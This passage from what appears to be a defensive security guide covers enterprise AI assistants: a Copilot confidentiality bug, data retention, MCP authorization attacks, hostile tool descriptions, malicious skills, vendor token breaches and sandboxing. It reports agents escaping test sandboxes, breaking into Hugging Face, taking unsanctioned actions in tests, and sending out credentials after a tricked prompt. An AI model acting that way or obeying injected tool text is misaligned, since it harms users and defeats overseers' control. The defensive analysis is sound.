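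The Agder files were open and searchable for five and a half years before anybody raised the alarm, which suggests that obscurity used to hide open files well. But cases like these don't show how common oversharing is. The available counts come mainly from security vendors. Security Magazine's *More than 1,000 Files Overexposed by Companies* (2019) reported that Varonis, which sells file security, examined 785 companies and found 22% of folders open to every employee. The previous year's figure was 21%, from a sample of Varonis's customers and potential customers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report finds enterprises are often their own worst enemy* (2018). Another vendor's count, quoted in *If You Can't Beat them, Join them* (2017), classed about 23% of cloud documents as broadly shared, including with outside partners, and found confidential or regulated data in 12% of those. That means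 about 3% of all the documents were both sensitive and broadly shared (0.23 × 0.12). None of these samples is random, and all of them predate AI assistants. Some folders may also be open for good reason, such as one holding the canteen menu.

Alice's company would learn more by checking its own files. It could list every file open to all staff, draw a few hundred at random and have somebody judge whether all staff should have access to each one. For the folders that fail, the quick remedy in SharePoint is Restricted Content Discovery, which hides a site from Copilot. Microsoft explains that this leaves users' permissions unchanged, so a different AI product that searches with Alice's access could still find the salaries. The slower remedy is to restrict the site to a named group, which closes it to everyone else, including people with old sharing links.

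### CW1226324

In early 2026 a fault in Copilot caused it to answer the second question incorrectly, though as far as anyone has reported, it still answered the first correctly. The fault affected the rule described above, which bars Copilot from processing messages with a certain label. According to itelio's *Microsoft Purview* (2025), Microsoft had scheduled the email version of this rule to roll out only between June and September 2025.

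A "code issue", as Microsoft called it, made Copilot Chat ignore the rule against using mail labeled Confidential when the messages were in Outlook's Sent Items or Drafts folders. A user who asked about a project could get a summary of those messages. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) says that other folders did not appear to be affected. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that a sent message presumably contains the thread below it, including other people's words.

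Microsoft issued alert CW1226324 on 3 February. The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* reports that Microsoft identified the cause and began deploying a fix within three hours. A week later, Microsoft dated the problem to 21 January. The Stack found the meaning of that date unclear, while Microsoft 365 for IT Pros takes it as the day customers first complained, which would make the fault older. On 19 February the fix was still reaching some customers. The fault therefore lasted at least 13 days before the alert and, for some customers, about four weeks in all. Microsoft did not say how many were affected, according to Willing (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security*.

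Microsoft replied that nobody had gained access to "information they weren't already authorized to see". That is a good answer to the first question, because Copilot searched with each user's own permissions and the messages were ones the user had written. But it doesn't answer the second, because customers had set the rule specifically for people who were entitled to read the mail. Everyone else was already shut out. Microsoft also said that its data protection policies had "remained intact". The policies did stay in place, but Copilot didn't follow them, and Microsoft conceded that Copilot is designed to exclude protected content.

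Getting the second question wrong can also lead to getting the first wrong. Suppose Alice has written to the lawyers about a dispute with the shipyard and labeled the message Confidential. On Friday she asks Copilot to summarize her week and pastes the result into the team's channel without reading it closely. She was authorized to see everything in the summary, but Bob wasn't. The confidential text could also end up in the same prompt as a hostile email, which is how EchoLeak worked. There is no report that either happened. Microsoft did not answer The Stack's questions about whether any data had left an organization or reached the wrong people inside one.

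Encryption would not have helped with these messages, because whoever encrypts a message always keeps the EXTRACT right to it, so Copilot is always allowed to return to Alice what she encrypted herself. The DLP rule was often the only control that could keep confidential messages in Sent Items and Drafts out of the prompt.

Alerts would not have helped much either. The rule produced no alerts or audit records when Microsoft previewed it, a gap criticized in Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Use Data Loss Prevention to Stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat* (2025). Microsoft has since added alerts, but an alert about a blocked file doesn't help an administrator find a file that the rule failed to block. A test can reveal that failure. With the fix in place, Microsoft 365 for IT Pros sent a Confidential message about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about the project, and Copilot refused to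 answer. Alice's company could plant such a message in every folder and have a program ask Copilot about it each morning. This would probably have caught the fault on the first day.

### Following the copies

When the assistant does process a document, it leaves copies behind. Suppose Jonas, who used to buy pumps for one of Alice's customers, asks the company to erase his personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people that right in many circumstances, with exceptions such as data needed for legal claims. Deleting him from the customer database is the easy part. The company could adopt a schedule like this one, in which the periods are only examples:

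| Copy | Who keeps it | For how long | May it train a model? | How Jonas's request reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers in Alice's chat history | The company, in its cloud account | One year | No | An administrator searches for his name |
| Full text in the security log | The security team | 90 days | No | The entry expires, or sooner if no investigation needs it |
| Cached answers | The orchestrator | One day | No | The entry expires |
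| Embeddings and indexed text | The company, in the index and its backups | As long as the source document | No | Deleting the document triggers deletion here |
| The assistant's memory | The application | Six months | No | A search by name and by source document |
| Text sent to the model | The model provider | As the contract states | Only if the contract allows it | The company passes on the request, or the copy expires |

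The chat history is easy to overlook, and a document's protection doesn't fully carry over to it. Microsoft's *Classify and protect Copilot content with sensitivity labels* explains that labels don't apply directly to prompts or responses. Files that Copilot generates are better covered. *Copilot Created the Document* (Kusenberg, 2026) reports that since July 2026 each of these files gets the highest label among its sources. A harmless report can therefore inherit a high label, as in information-flow control.

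A cache stores an answer so that the application can reuse it. If Alice's answer about Jonas is still in the cache after the company has deleted his record, the next person who asks will get it, so either the period must be short or the deletion must clear the cache. (The cache must also keep answers for different users apart, or Bob could receive one that depended on Alice's permissions.)

Embeddings are lists of numbers, so the company can't search them for Jonas's name. The index needs to link each embedding to its source document, and the database has to erase the embedding, not just mark it as deleted. Backups are hard to edit, and destroying their encryption key also makes everything else encrypted with that key unreadable. Removing Jonas's data from the assistant's memory is harder still, because the assistant may have written a note that concerns him without naming him, such as "the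 buyer at the Rotterdam plant prefers calls before nine". The company could find that note if it had a record of which messages each note came from.

The contract determines how the provider may keep and use its copy of the data, and the terms for a company account may differ from those Alice accepted for a personal one. The company should find out how long the provider keeps prompts and answers, including any it sets aside to check for abuse, and whether its subcontractors keep them too. Before sharing any data, the company should also get a firm answer on whether the provider will train models on it, because deleting a prompt does not remove what a model has already learned from it. In the Australian trial, Microsoft gave assurances that it kept users' data in Australia and did not train models on it. Even so, some agencies allowed sensitive information in Copilot while others banned it.

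### Records for investigators, or less personal data

Jonas reasonably wants the company to keep as little data as possible, but an investigator would also have good reason to want it to keep everything, since without the full prompt it may be impossible to tell which email contained the instruction that misled the assistant.

The Copilot fault gives a rough idea of how long companies need to keep logs. According to The Stack, the alert went largely unnoticed until the press reported it two weeks later, which would be around 17 February. A company that learned of the fault then and kept 14 days of logs could have looked back only to 3 February, missing the first 13 days. With 30 days of logs, it could have looked back to 18 January, just before the earliest date Microsoft gave. At Agder, even a year of logs would have covered less than a fifth of the exposure.

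The company can ease the conflict by setting different rules for the text of conversations and the facts about them. Microsoft's audit log records each Copilot interaction but omits the prompt and the response, which authorized staff can retrieve through eDiscovery, a search tool for legal and compliance work. One of the administrator roles that can edit Copilot's DLP rules cannot read prompts or responses. Alice's company could keep the time, the user, the tools called and the document identifiers for a year, and the full text for 90 days in a store that two people must open together. If it suspects an attack, it can keep the relevant conversations for longer. The identifiers become much less useful if somebody deletes the documents they refer to, so investigators who start in the eleventh month may learn that the assistant read a certain email but be unable to recover its contents.

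A public body may have to keep a record of a conversation that a private company would be right to delete. The Australian evaluation quotes the government of Victoria's position that records created with AI are public records and that agencies must manage them accordingly. Trial participants were unsure whether freedom of information law covered meeting transcripts. Switching transcripts off is not a simple solution, because Copilot in Teams then also loses auditing, eDiscovery and retention.

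## Connected services: connectors, tool servers and outside vendors

Outside companies other than the model provider may also handle Alice's data, since each service that her company connects to the assistant can add one. Some of these companies also store credentials that let their software act for her. In two breaches, one in 2025 and one in 2026, attackers stole such credentials from makers of AI products and used them directly, without having to trick a model.

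### One tool call through MCP

Suppose Alice asks where Norland's castings are. The assistant puts the question to a parcel-tracking vendor, which gets the position from the freight carrier. Under MCP, the connector consists of two programs: a client inside the assistant and a server that the vendor runs. The request involves these parts:

| Part | In this example | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Alice's assistant | Runs the model and the orchestrator |
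| Client | The half of the connector inside the assistant | Holds the access token and exchanges messages with the server |
| Server | The tracking vendor's program | Offers tools, here one called `track_parcel` |
| Authorization server | The vendor's sign-in service | Issues tokens for the server |
| Downstream service | The carrier's shipment system | Supplies the position |

Before the first call, the client needs a token. For a server on the internet, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) adds a search for the right authorization server and some further checks to the OAuth sign-in that Alice used for her mail:

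1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and replies with the location of a document about itself and, ideally, the scope that the request needs.
2. That document identifies the authorization server. The client fetches the authorization server's own description and records its identifier, called the issuer.
3. The client generates a one-time secret and opens Alice's browser at the authorization server. The request includes a fingerprint of the secret and the address of the tracking server, where the client will use the token.
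4. After Alice approves, the temporary code comes back to the client, ideally with the issuer's identifier, which the client compares with the one it recorded.
5. The client sends the secret along with the code to get the access token, so a thief who intercepted only the code couldn't use it.

The client can then send the tool request. In shortened form, it looks like this:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
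Authorization: Bearer eyJhbGciOi...
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: track_parcel

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "track_parcel",
            "arguments": {"parcel": "NL-4471"}}}
```

The tracking server checks the token, gets the position from the carrier and returns it, and the orchestrator adds it to the prompt. (If the company uses Enterprise-Managed Authorization, the identity provider's approval replaces Alice's.)

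Some MCP servers run on the user's computer instead. The host starts them like any other program, and they have the user's rights on that computer. They read their credentials from the computer's settings, so the OAuth steps don't apply to them.

### Tokens that work at only one server

Because the client gave the tracking server's address in the third step, the authorization server can write that address into the token as its audience. The tracking server must then reject any token issued for a different audience. Alice might also use a translation service whose tokens come from the same authorization server. If the tracking server skipped the audience check, a dishonest employee of the translation service could take the token that Alice's assistant sent there, present it to the tracking server and look up her parcels.

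The tracking server also must not pass Alice's token on to the carrier, a practice called token passthrough. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons. The carrier would have to make the same mistake of accepting a token meant for another service. It might also log the request under the wrong program. Anyone who stole the token could use it directly with the carrier, bypassing the tracking server's limits on its users. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the server to use a separate token issued by the carrier's authorization server.

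This arrangement is common. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 119 servers in detail and found that 81 of them connected to a further service this way. The arrangement limits what each token can do, but a server that follows the rule may store downstream tokens for all its customers, which makes it a more attractive target.

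A server in the middle can also become a confused deputy. The tracking vendor may use a single client ID at the carrier for every customer's assistant. When Alice first approves the connection, the carrier's sign-in page stores a cookie in her browser recording her consent for that ID. An attacker can then register their own program with the tracking server and send Alice a link that starts a new connection. If she clicks it, the carrier finds the cookie and skips the consent screen. The tracking server sends the resulting code to the attacker's address, and the attacker exchanges it for a token that lets them act as Alice. To prevent this, the tracking server has to show Alice its own consent page, naming the program that is requesting access, before it sends her to the carrier.

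### What changed in July 2026

Model Context Protocol (2026) announced a new version of the specification on 28 July. Several of its authorization changes prevent a client from confusing one authorization server with another, which matters more as assistants connect to dozens of services.

In a mix-up attack, the attacker runs one of the authorization servers that Alice's assistant uses. When the assistant sends her browser there, the attacker redirects it to an honest authorization server, where she approves what looks like a normal request. The honest server returns a code to the assistant, which treats the code as coming from the attacker's server and sends it there along with the one-time secret from the third step. The secret therefore gives no protection, and the attacker can redeem both at the honest server.

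Under the new rules, the client must compare the issuer's identifier in the response with the one it recorded, and stop if they differ. If the authorization server has announced that it always includes the identifier, the client must also reject a response without one. But the specification only recommends that authorization servers include it, and doesn't yet require it. When an honest server neither includes nor announces it, the client proceeds as before, and the attack still works. The specification's maintainers expect to require the identifier in a later version.

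Clients must also record which authorization server issued their own credentials and use them only with that server. If a tool server switches to a new authorization server, the client has to register again.

Previously, a program could register on the spot with an authorization server it had never contacted, under any name it chose. The new version deprecates this method but keeps it available for compatibility. The preferred replacement is a Client ID Metadata Document, a file on the client maker's website whose address serves as the client's ID. The authorization server fetches the file and checks that it lists the return address given in the request. This proves that the client's maker controls the website, but not which program on Alice's laptop is waiting for the code. Malware there could use the genuine assistant's ID and receive the code, so authorization servers should show an extra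 warning when the return address is on the user's own machine. Fetching the file also creates a risk, because a stranger supplies the address and could point the authorization server at a private system inside its own network.

Clients used to start with a handshake, receive a session ID and include it in every later request. In the largest change, Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) explains, each request now carries all the information needed to answer it, so any of a vendor's machines can respond. If a server needs to remember something between calls, it returns a handle, such as an order number, which the model includes as an argument in the next call.

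Suppose Alice asks the assistant to arrange a collection. The tracking server creates a draft and returns the handle `order-1042`. If the server lets anyone with a handle edit the draft, another customer can try `order-1043` and change a stranger's delivery address. Handles should therefore be random and expire. They could still leak, because they appear as ordinary text in the prompt and perhaps in the logs, so the server should also store each draft under the identity in the user's token, which makes a leaked handle useless to anyone else.

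Each request also repeats the method and tool name in its headers, as in the example above, so a gateway in front of the server can allow `track_parcel` and refuse `redirect_parcel` without reading the body. The server still has to check that the tool name in the header matches the one in the body. Otherwise, a caller could get past the gateway by putting `track_parcel` in the header and `redirect_parcel` in the body.

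Tabata (2026) argues in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that none of these authorization rules is new, since OAuth deployments have used such checks for years. That is a point in the rules' favor, but it also means builders could have applied them earlier.

### What builders still have to do

Authorization remains optional in MCP, so a server can follow the protocol and still let anyone call its tools. A server that requires tokens has to check more than the token's scope. A token for updating parcels shows that Alice may update some parcels, but the server still has to look up whether parcel NL-4471 belongs to her company.

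Scopes also tend to grow. If the server doesn't specify which scope a request needs, the client asks for every scope the server lists. If a later request needs more access, the client asks for the new scope along with the old ones, so it doesn't lose any. By the end of a long task, Alice's token may allow far more than the current step requires. The protocol's guidance recommends starting with a small set of read-only scopes, but this doesn't help if a builder lists everything under one scope called "full-access". Dantuluri and Sundi found that MCP also has no way to narrow authority when one agent hands work to another.

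Zhou and colleagues used two search engines for internet-connected devices to find 28,715 possible Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers. They sent each one an MCP greeting and confirmed 7,973. Of these, 40.55% offered their tools without any authentication, 29% used fixed tokens or API keys, and 30.45% used OAuth. Most of the unauthenticated servers they sampled looked like tests or demonstrations, but one exposed a company's internal customer database by mistake, with more than 5,000 records including names, phone numbers and addresses.

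The 119 servers the researchers examined in detail all used OAuth, and each had at least one flaw, for a total of 325. Flaws in on-the-spot registration affected 96.6% of the servers. However, the researchers chose only servers that supported this kind of registration and had to leave out 316 whose owners strictly restricted access, so better-protected servers are probably underrepresented.

Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, went further and tested how servers behaved. In July 2026 Padilla confirmed 640 public servers, probed 414 of them and found 68 vulnerabilities. Some let an outsider insert database commands or make the server send requests into its own cloud network. Padilla also reports that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, though some may have used another form of authentication. In Zhou and colleagues' sample, about 70% of servers lacked OAuth, and two-fifths of those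 used keys or fixed tokens instead. Of 464 servers that Padilla confirmed in one run, 41.6% were gone three days later. Padilla takes this as a sign of deployment without security review, though abandoned experiments would produce the same pattern.

Studies of published MCP vulnerabilities find familiar programming errors. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) confirmed that 24 of 119 entries it examined from the public vulnerability list concerned MCP. Most were command injection (the server runs part of an argument as a command), path traversal (a file name leads outside the permitted folder) or remote code execution. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) searched more widely, including the security reports of 100 popular open-source projects, and collected 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers. These counts include only vulnerabilities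 that someone found and reported, so they don't show how common the errors are.

### Descriptions, answers and later changes

Authorization controls who can call a server, but it doesn't protect the assistant from the server's author, who writes the tool descriptions that the orchestrator puts in the prompt. The author of `track_parcel` could write that its "reference" argument must contain the sender's current contract. The model might then use the assistant's access to the document store to find Norland's contract and send it to the tracking vendor, which has no access to the store itself.

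A tool's description can influence requests unrelated to that tool, because it is normally in the prompt whenever the connector is on. It also gets past some of the strongest defenses, such as CaMeL, whose planner never receives Norland's mail but needs the tool descriptions to write a program. The results a tool returns are untrusted for the same reason as mail, but an information-flow system can keep them away from the planner, which it can't do with descriptions.

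In an attack called a rug pull, a server offers accurately described tools until users have approved it, then changes what those tools do. Under the July specification, a client can subscribe to notices of changes to a server's tool list, but the server sends those notices itself, so a malicious one can leave them out. It can also keep a tool's description and change only the code behind it, which no client can see.

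Companies have four main ways to control what they connect:

| Measure | How it works | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pinning | The company records a fingerprint of the approved package or tool descriptions, and the host refuses anything that doesn't match | A remote server's code can change behind the same description |
| Signing | The publisher signs a release, and the host checks the signature | The publisher may be malicious, or a thief may have its signing key |
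| Registry | Users install only from a list whose operator can remove entries | An attacker can publish the same thing again under another name |
| Review | A person or program inspects the tool before approval | The inspection may miss something, and it covers only that version |

Pinning works best for a server that runs on Alice's laptop, because the fingerprint can cover all its code. For the tracking vendor's server, the host can pin only the descriptions. It should compare them with the pinned copy each time it fetches the list and, if they differ, turn the connector off until somebody has read the new text. Somebody will have to review honest vendors' revisions too, but the check removes the easiest kind of rug pull.

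Registries vary in size and in how carefully they are run. Claude's directory lists more than 950 servers, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), while Padilla cites a count of over 21,000 servers reachable on the public internet. The best evidence on what registries contain comes from agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that teach an agent a task. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) scanned 31,132 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025 and found high-severity problems, which may be careless mistakes, in 5.2%. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) looked for deliberate harm and confirmed malicious behavior in 157 of 98,380 skills, or about 0.16%. One attacker was responsible for more than half of the malicious activity.

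The marketplaces removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them, so removal works once someone has found the problem. But *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), which confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand, reports that the same skill often returned under a new name or author. A company can avoid most of this risk by letting employees install skills only from a short list it has approved.

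### Salesloft Drift: tokens for hundreds of customers

Choosing vendors carefully doesn't help if an honest vendor loses its customers' credentials. Salesloft's Drift is an AI chat agent for company websites. According to The Record, customers typically connect it to other systems, including Salesforce, where many companies store customer records, to keep track of their dealings with buyers. Each customer that connected Drift to another system granted it OAuth access, and Drift stored the resulting tokens.

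An attacker had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing source code, from March to June 2025. The attacker downloaded code, added a guest user and explored the company's systems, then got into Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud and took the tokens. CyberScoop reported that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account or the Drift environment, or why the tokens were in that environment.

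Larsen, Lin and colleagues at Google (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attacker used the tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce systems from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attacker typically counted the accounts, users and support cases, then fetched details, with one query covering up to 10,000 support cases. The attacker searched the results for passwords and cloud access keys, which could open further systems. Tokens for another Drift product also gave access to a very small number of Google mail accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens.

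The attacker used valid tokens rather than exploiting a flaw in Salesforce. Granting Drift narrower permissions would have limited the damage at each customer. A chatbot may need to look up a contact and record a conversation, but there is little reason to let it export thousands of support cases. A cap on how many records Drift could read per hour would also have helped. Shorter-lived access tokens would have helped less, because the attacker also had the refresh tokens. Tying the tokens to a key could have made the stolen copies useless, but only if Drift kept the key where the attacker couldn't reach it.

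### Vercel: one employee's "Allow All"

Vercel hosts websites and web applications for other companies. In June 2025, Context.ai released an AI office suite for consumers, with agents that could act in users' other applications. Vercel was not a customer, but at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions in Google Workspace, according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026).

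In March 2026 Context.ai found an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment. It hired investigators, informed one customer and shut the environment down. Not until April did it realize, using information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens. Shutting down the servers did not cancel those tokens, because Google had issued them.

According to Vercel (2026), the attacker used this access to take over the employee's Google Workspace account, and from there reached the employee's Vercel account and then Vercel's internal systems. The attacker listed and decrypted customers' environment variables. These settings, which an application reads when it runs, often include database passwords and API keys. The attacker obtained only variables that customers had not marked as sensitive. Vercel disclosed the breach on 19 April and declared the incident closed on 16 October.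 It described those affected as "a limited subset of customers" and a small number of accounts that it found later.

Some early accounts of the Vercel breach differ. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) first dated the initial compromise to June 2024, then corrected this to February 2026, when malware infected a Context.ai employee's computer. It also describes the variables as unencrypted, whereas Vercel says the attacker decrypted them. TechRadar's *Vercel identifies more accounts 'with evidence of prior compromise'* reported on further affected accounts in April. Vercel's final bulletin says some accounts with signs of compromise are unrelated to the incident, and that those compromises don't appear to have begun on Vercel's systems.

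An administrator at Vercel could have stopped the attack at the start by requiring approval before any outside application could get broad access to the company's Google accounts. Context.ai says Vercel's settings appear to have allowed the employee to grant this access alone. Trend Micro reports that variables were non-sensitive unless a customer marked them otherwise. Making them sensitive by default would have limited the damage by protecting the passwords of customers who never changed the setting.

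### How much of this is new

Both breaches can be read as ordinary supply-chain failures, in which an attacker reaches many companies through a supplier they all use. Neither they nor BodySnatcher involved prompt injection. Vendors were losing tokens, and employees were granting too much access, long before AI agents existed. Much of the malicious code in agent marketplaces also relies on older techniques. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from a public marketplace and found that 86.3% used the old trick of a fake prerequisite, which the user or agent supposedly has to install before the skill will work. It concludes that most of the sample was supply-chain abuse in a new setting.

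In these cases, AI products mainly increased how much access users grant. A program that only edits presentations has little reason to request access to someone's mail, but an agent meant to work across all of a user's applications does need it. Because nobody can list the agent's future tasks, choosing "Allow All" can seem sensible. The vendor then holds tokens for many services. Theft may also be harder to notice, since the agent may normally read hundreds of records for its user and a thief's activity can look similar.

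Tool descriptions create a risk that has no close equivalent in older software. A malicious package has to run code, and a stolen token gives access only to what its owner granted. A hostile tool server can use permissions that nobody gave it, because its descriptions can get the assistant to fetch a document and send it as an argument. *MalSkillBench* likewise describes skills that use plain language to rewrite an agent's identity and goals. There is much less evidence of large losses from such attacks than from stolen tokens, so Alice's company should begin with the older remedies: a list of approved vendors, narrow grants and an administrator's consent for each new connection. It could also guard against hostile descriptions by keeping newly added servers out of conversations where the assistant can open contracts or read mail.

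## The runtime: isolation, secrets and outbound traffic

Alice wants to know how late Norland's deliveries usually are. Her company has recently given the assistant a code tool, so the model writes a short Python program that compares promised and actual dates over three years, and the orchestrator runs it. To the orchestrator, this is a single tool call, but the program can read files, start other programs and open network connections, with all the rights of the account it runs under. If Norland's mail is still in the prompt, the hidden line may have influenced the program.

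The company needs to limit the runtime, the environment in which the code runs, as well as check the call before it runs. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out that once an application hands control to another program, it can no longer monitor or control what that program does. The operating system can, because programs have to go through it to open a file or a connection.

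A browser agent needs these protections too. Each page it opens can run scripts, and the browser may hold cookies that keep Alice signed in to other services. ceLLMate can check the resulting web requests, but Christodorescu and colleagues explain that it relies on website developers for information about what those requests mean. A separate browser without saved logins protects her accounts even on sites whose developers don't provide that information.

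### Limits on files, processes and network

A sandbox restricts what the code inside it can reach. Alice's program only needs to read a copy of the delivery records and write a chart to a temporary folder, so the sandbox can block the rest of the disk. The program can also run without administrator rights. Capping its memory and the number of processes it starts keeps a faulty loop from bringing down the machine. It needs no network access, because the orchestrator can copy the records in and the chart out. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* gives settings for all these restrictions in Docker, a common program for running containers. Its example allows 2 GB of memory and 100 processes.

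File and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that without network limits, code can send out any secret file it can read, and without file limits, it can easily escape the sandbox and regain network access.

Some files inside the working folder also need protection. Many coding agents read settings there that define hooks, which are commands that run automatically at certain moments, often outside the sandbox. NVIDIA wants the operating system to stop agents from changing these files, even with the user's approval. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes flaws in Claude Code that let a project's settings run commands before the user had said whether to trust the folder, but Claude Code now waits for the user's answer.

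A company should also check which parts of a product its sandbox covers. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands, but Anthropic warns that file tools, MCP servers and hooks still run directly on the user's machine.

### Strength and cost

The kernel is the core of the operating system, and it handles programs' requests for files, memory and connections. If sandboxed code shares a kernel with the rest of the machine, a flaw in that kernel may let the code out. The main forms of isolation compare as follows, with costs from Anthropic's deployment guide:

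| Isolation | What separates the code from the machine | Cost | Where a flaw could let code out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | Rules that the shared kernel applies to each process | Very low | The kernel |
| Container | A separate view of files, processes and network, on the shared kernel | Low | The kernel or careless settings |
| gVisor | A program that answers most kernel requests itself | Almost none for calculation; simple requests about 2× slower; constant opening and closing of files up to 10–200× slower | gVisor, then the kernel |
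| Firecracker microVM | A small virtual machine with its own kernel | Under 125 milliseconds to start; less than 5 MiB of extra memory | The software that runs the virtual machine |

gVisor's worst figures apply to unusual workloads. *Caging the Agents*, which describes a healthcare deployment, puts the cost at 2–5 milliseconds per new connection and 20–40% on reading files in sequence. By comparison, *Caging the Agents* (2026) gives 500–3,000 milliseconds for the model's reply.

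Start-up time matters more for very short jobs. *Sandlock* (2026) argues that containers and microVMs are disproportionate for a program that runs for 50 milliseconds. If an agent ran 200 such programs, each in a new microVM, starting the microVMs would take a total of 25 seconds. The agent could instead use one microVM for the whole task. Keeping it after the task ends is riskier, as NVIDIA warns, because secrets and code from earlier work accumulate inside.

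In the cloud, AWS, E2B and Vercel run untrusted code in Firecracker virtual machines, according to *SideKernel* (2026). On Macs, the coding tool Cursor uses an operating-system sandbox instead, because virtual machines started too slowly and used too much memory, as Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland explain in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*.

NVIDIA considers gVisor potentially weaker than a full virtual machine, but Anthropic in effect counters that a virtual machine is only as good as the software that runs it and emulates its devices. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* describes an August 2026 test in which a model built for security work escaped from an ordinary virtual machine but not from Firecracker, which emulates far fewer devices. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that in July models under evaluation escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging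 Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so isolation can fail against capable agents.

An agent can also do harm without escaping, as agents did in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs and calls this a failure of authority rather than containment.

Isolation can also make monitoring harder for security teams. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer, and the customer's security software can't see inside that machine. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring.

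### Fewer prompts

Within a sandbox, the agent can run harmless commands without asking. Anthropic found in October 2025 that sandboxing cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84% in internal use. Betts and colleagues later reported that sandboxed agents in Cursor stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, and that about a third of requests on supported platforms ran in the sandbox. The reductions measure interruptions rather than attacks prevented, and they don't show which sandbox is better because the two products asked for approval in different situations to begin with. Fewer prompts should still reduce approval fatigue if the remaining ones concern actions that matter.

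At first, Cursor's agents kept retrying blocked commands without requesting more access. They recovered much better once the error message specified which restriction had caused the failure.

### Keys in the environment or behind a broker

Alice next asks for a chart that includes castings still in transit. The freight carrier gives their positions to any program that presents the company's key, so the program that draws the chart needs a network connection and a secret, the key.

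Developers often put such a key in an environment variable, as Vercel's customers did. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that many agent frameworks guide developers to store keys this way, unencrypted. Any code that receives the variable can print the key into the model's context or send it elsewhere. Jin, Guo and Cheung object in *CapSeal* (2026) that this lets the agent reveal the key as well as use it.

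Keys stored in ordinary files are exposed too. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup but also asked it to send out the employee's cloud credentials. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The request came from the user, so defenses that look for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and outbound traffic would have helped.

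A credential broker keeps the key outside the sandbox. Ghosh (2026), in *Tracekit Box*, and Docker's *Manage credentials* describe versions that work broadly like this:

1. The company gives the broker the carrier's key and specifies which host may receive it, and in which header of the request.
2. The sandbox receives a meaningless placeholder.
3. The model's program asks the carrier for the shipments, with the placeholder where the key belongs.
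4. The broker, a separate process, intercepts the request, checks the host and replaces the placeholder with the key.
5. The carrier answers. If the answer repeats the key, the broker masks it before the program sees the rest.

The key never enters the model's context because neither the program nor its output contains it. But the broker has to decrypt the program's web traffic to insert the key, so the sandbox must trust a certificate the broker controls. Ghosh limits this certificate to the hosts that have a stored key. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) announced a similar service in April.

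Some brokers check the action as well as the host. When Claude Code on the web uploads code to GitHub, a proxy outside the sandbox confirms that the upload goes to the permitted branch before adding the real token. The agent therefore can't change other branches, even if the token covers them.

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, used 16 probes to test their company's broker, which adds API keys to outgoing requests. Code in the sandbox searched its environment and files for credentials, and sent requests to services that echo back whatever they receive. It never found a key, even though its request to GitHub succeeded. The test was small and didn't try redirects or a hostile service at the approved address. With a second connector, the broker put the key in the wrong part of the request, so the request was refused, but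 nothing leaked.

A broker is better at preventing theft of a key than misuse of it. Kenney and colleagues score threats by likelihood and impact. They judge that a broker lowers the score for discovering a key in the runtime from 20 to 4, but lowers the score for a connector with excessive permissions only from 20 to 15. Masking is also imperfect. Docker's broker doesn't inspect messages sent over WebSocket, a type of continuous connection, or recognize a key that a service has split into pieces.

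### The ways out

An attacker who gets the assistant to collect prices still has to get them out of the company. Outbound traffic is the last crossing at which the company can stop them, and it includes much more than mail:

| Exit | How data can leave | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Web requests from code or a browser | In the address, headers or body | Refuse connections by default and send permitted ones through a proxy |
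| Messages | In the text or an attachment | Check recipients and contents at the gateway; ask Alice about unusual ones |
| Links | In the address, when somebody clicks | Remove unverified links or show the full address first |
| Loaded images and link previews | In the address, without a click | Block automatic loading and switch previews off |
| Name lookups | In the name itself | Give the sandbox no lookup service; let the proxy look up approved names |

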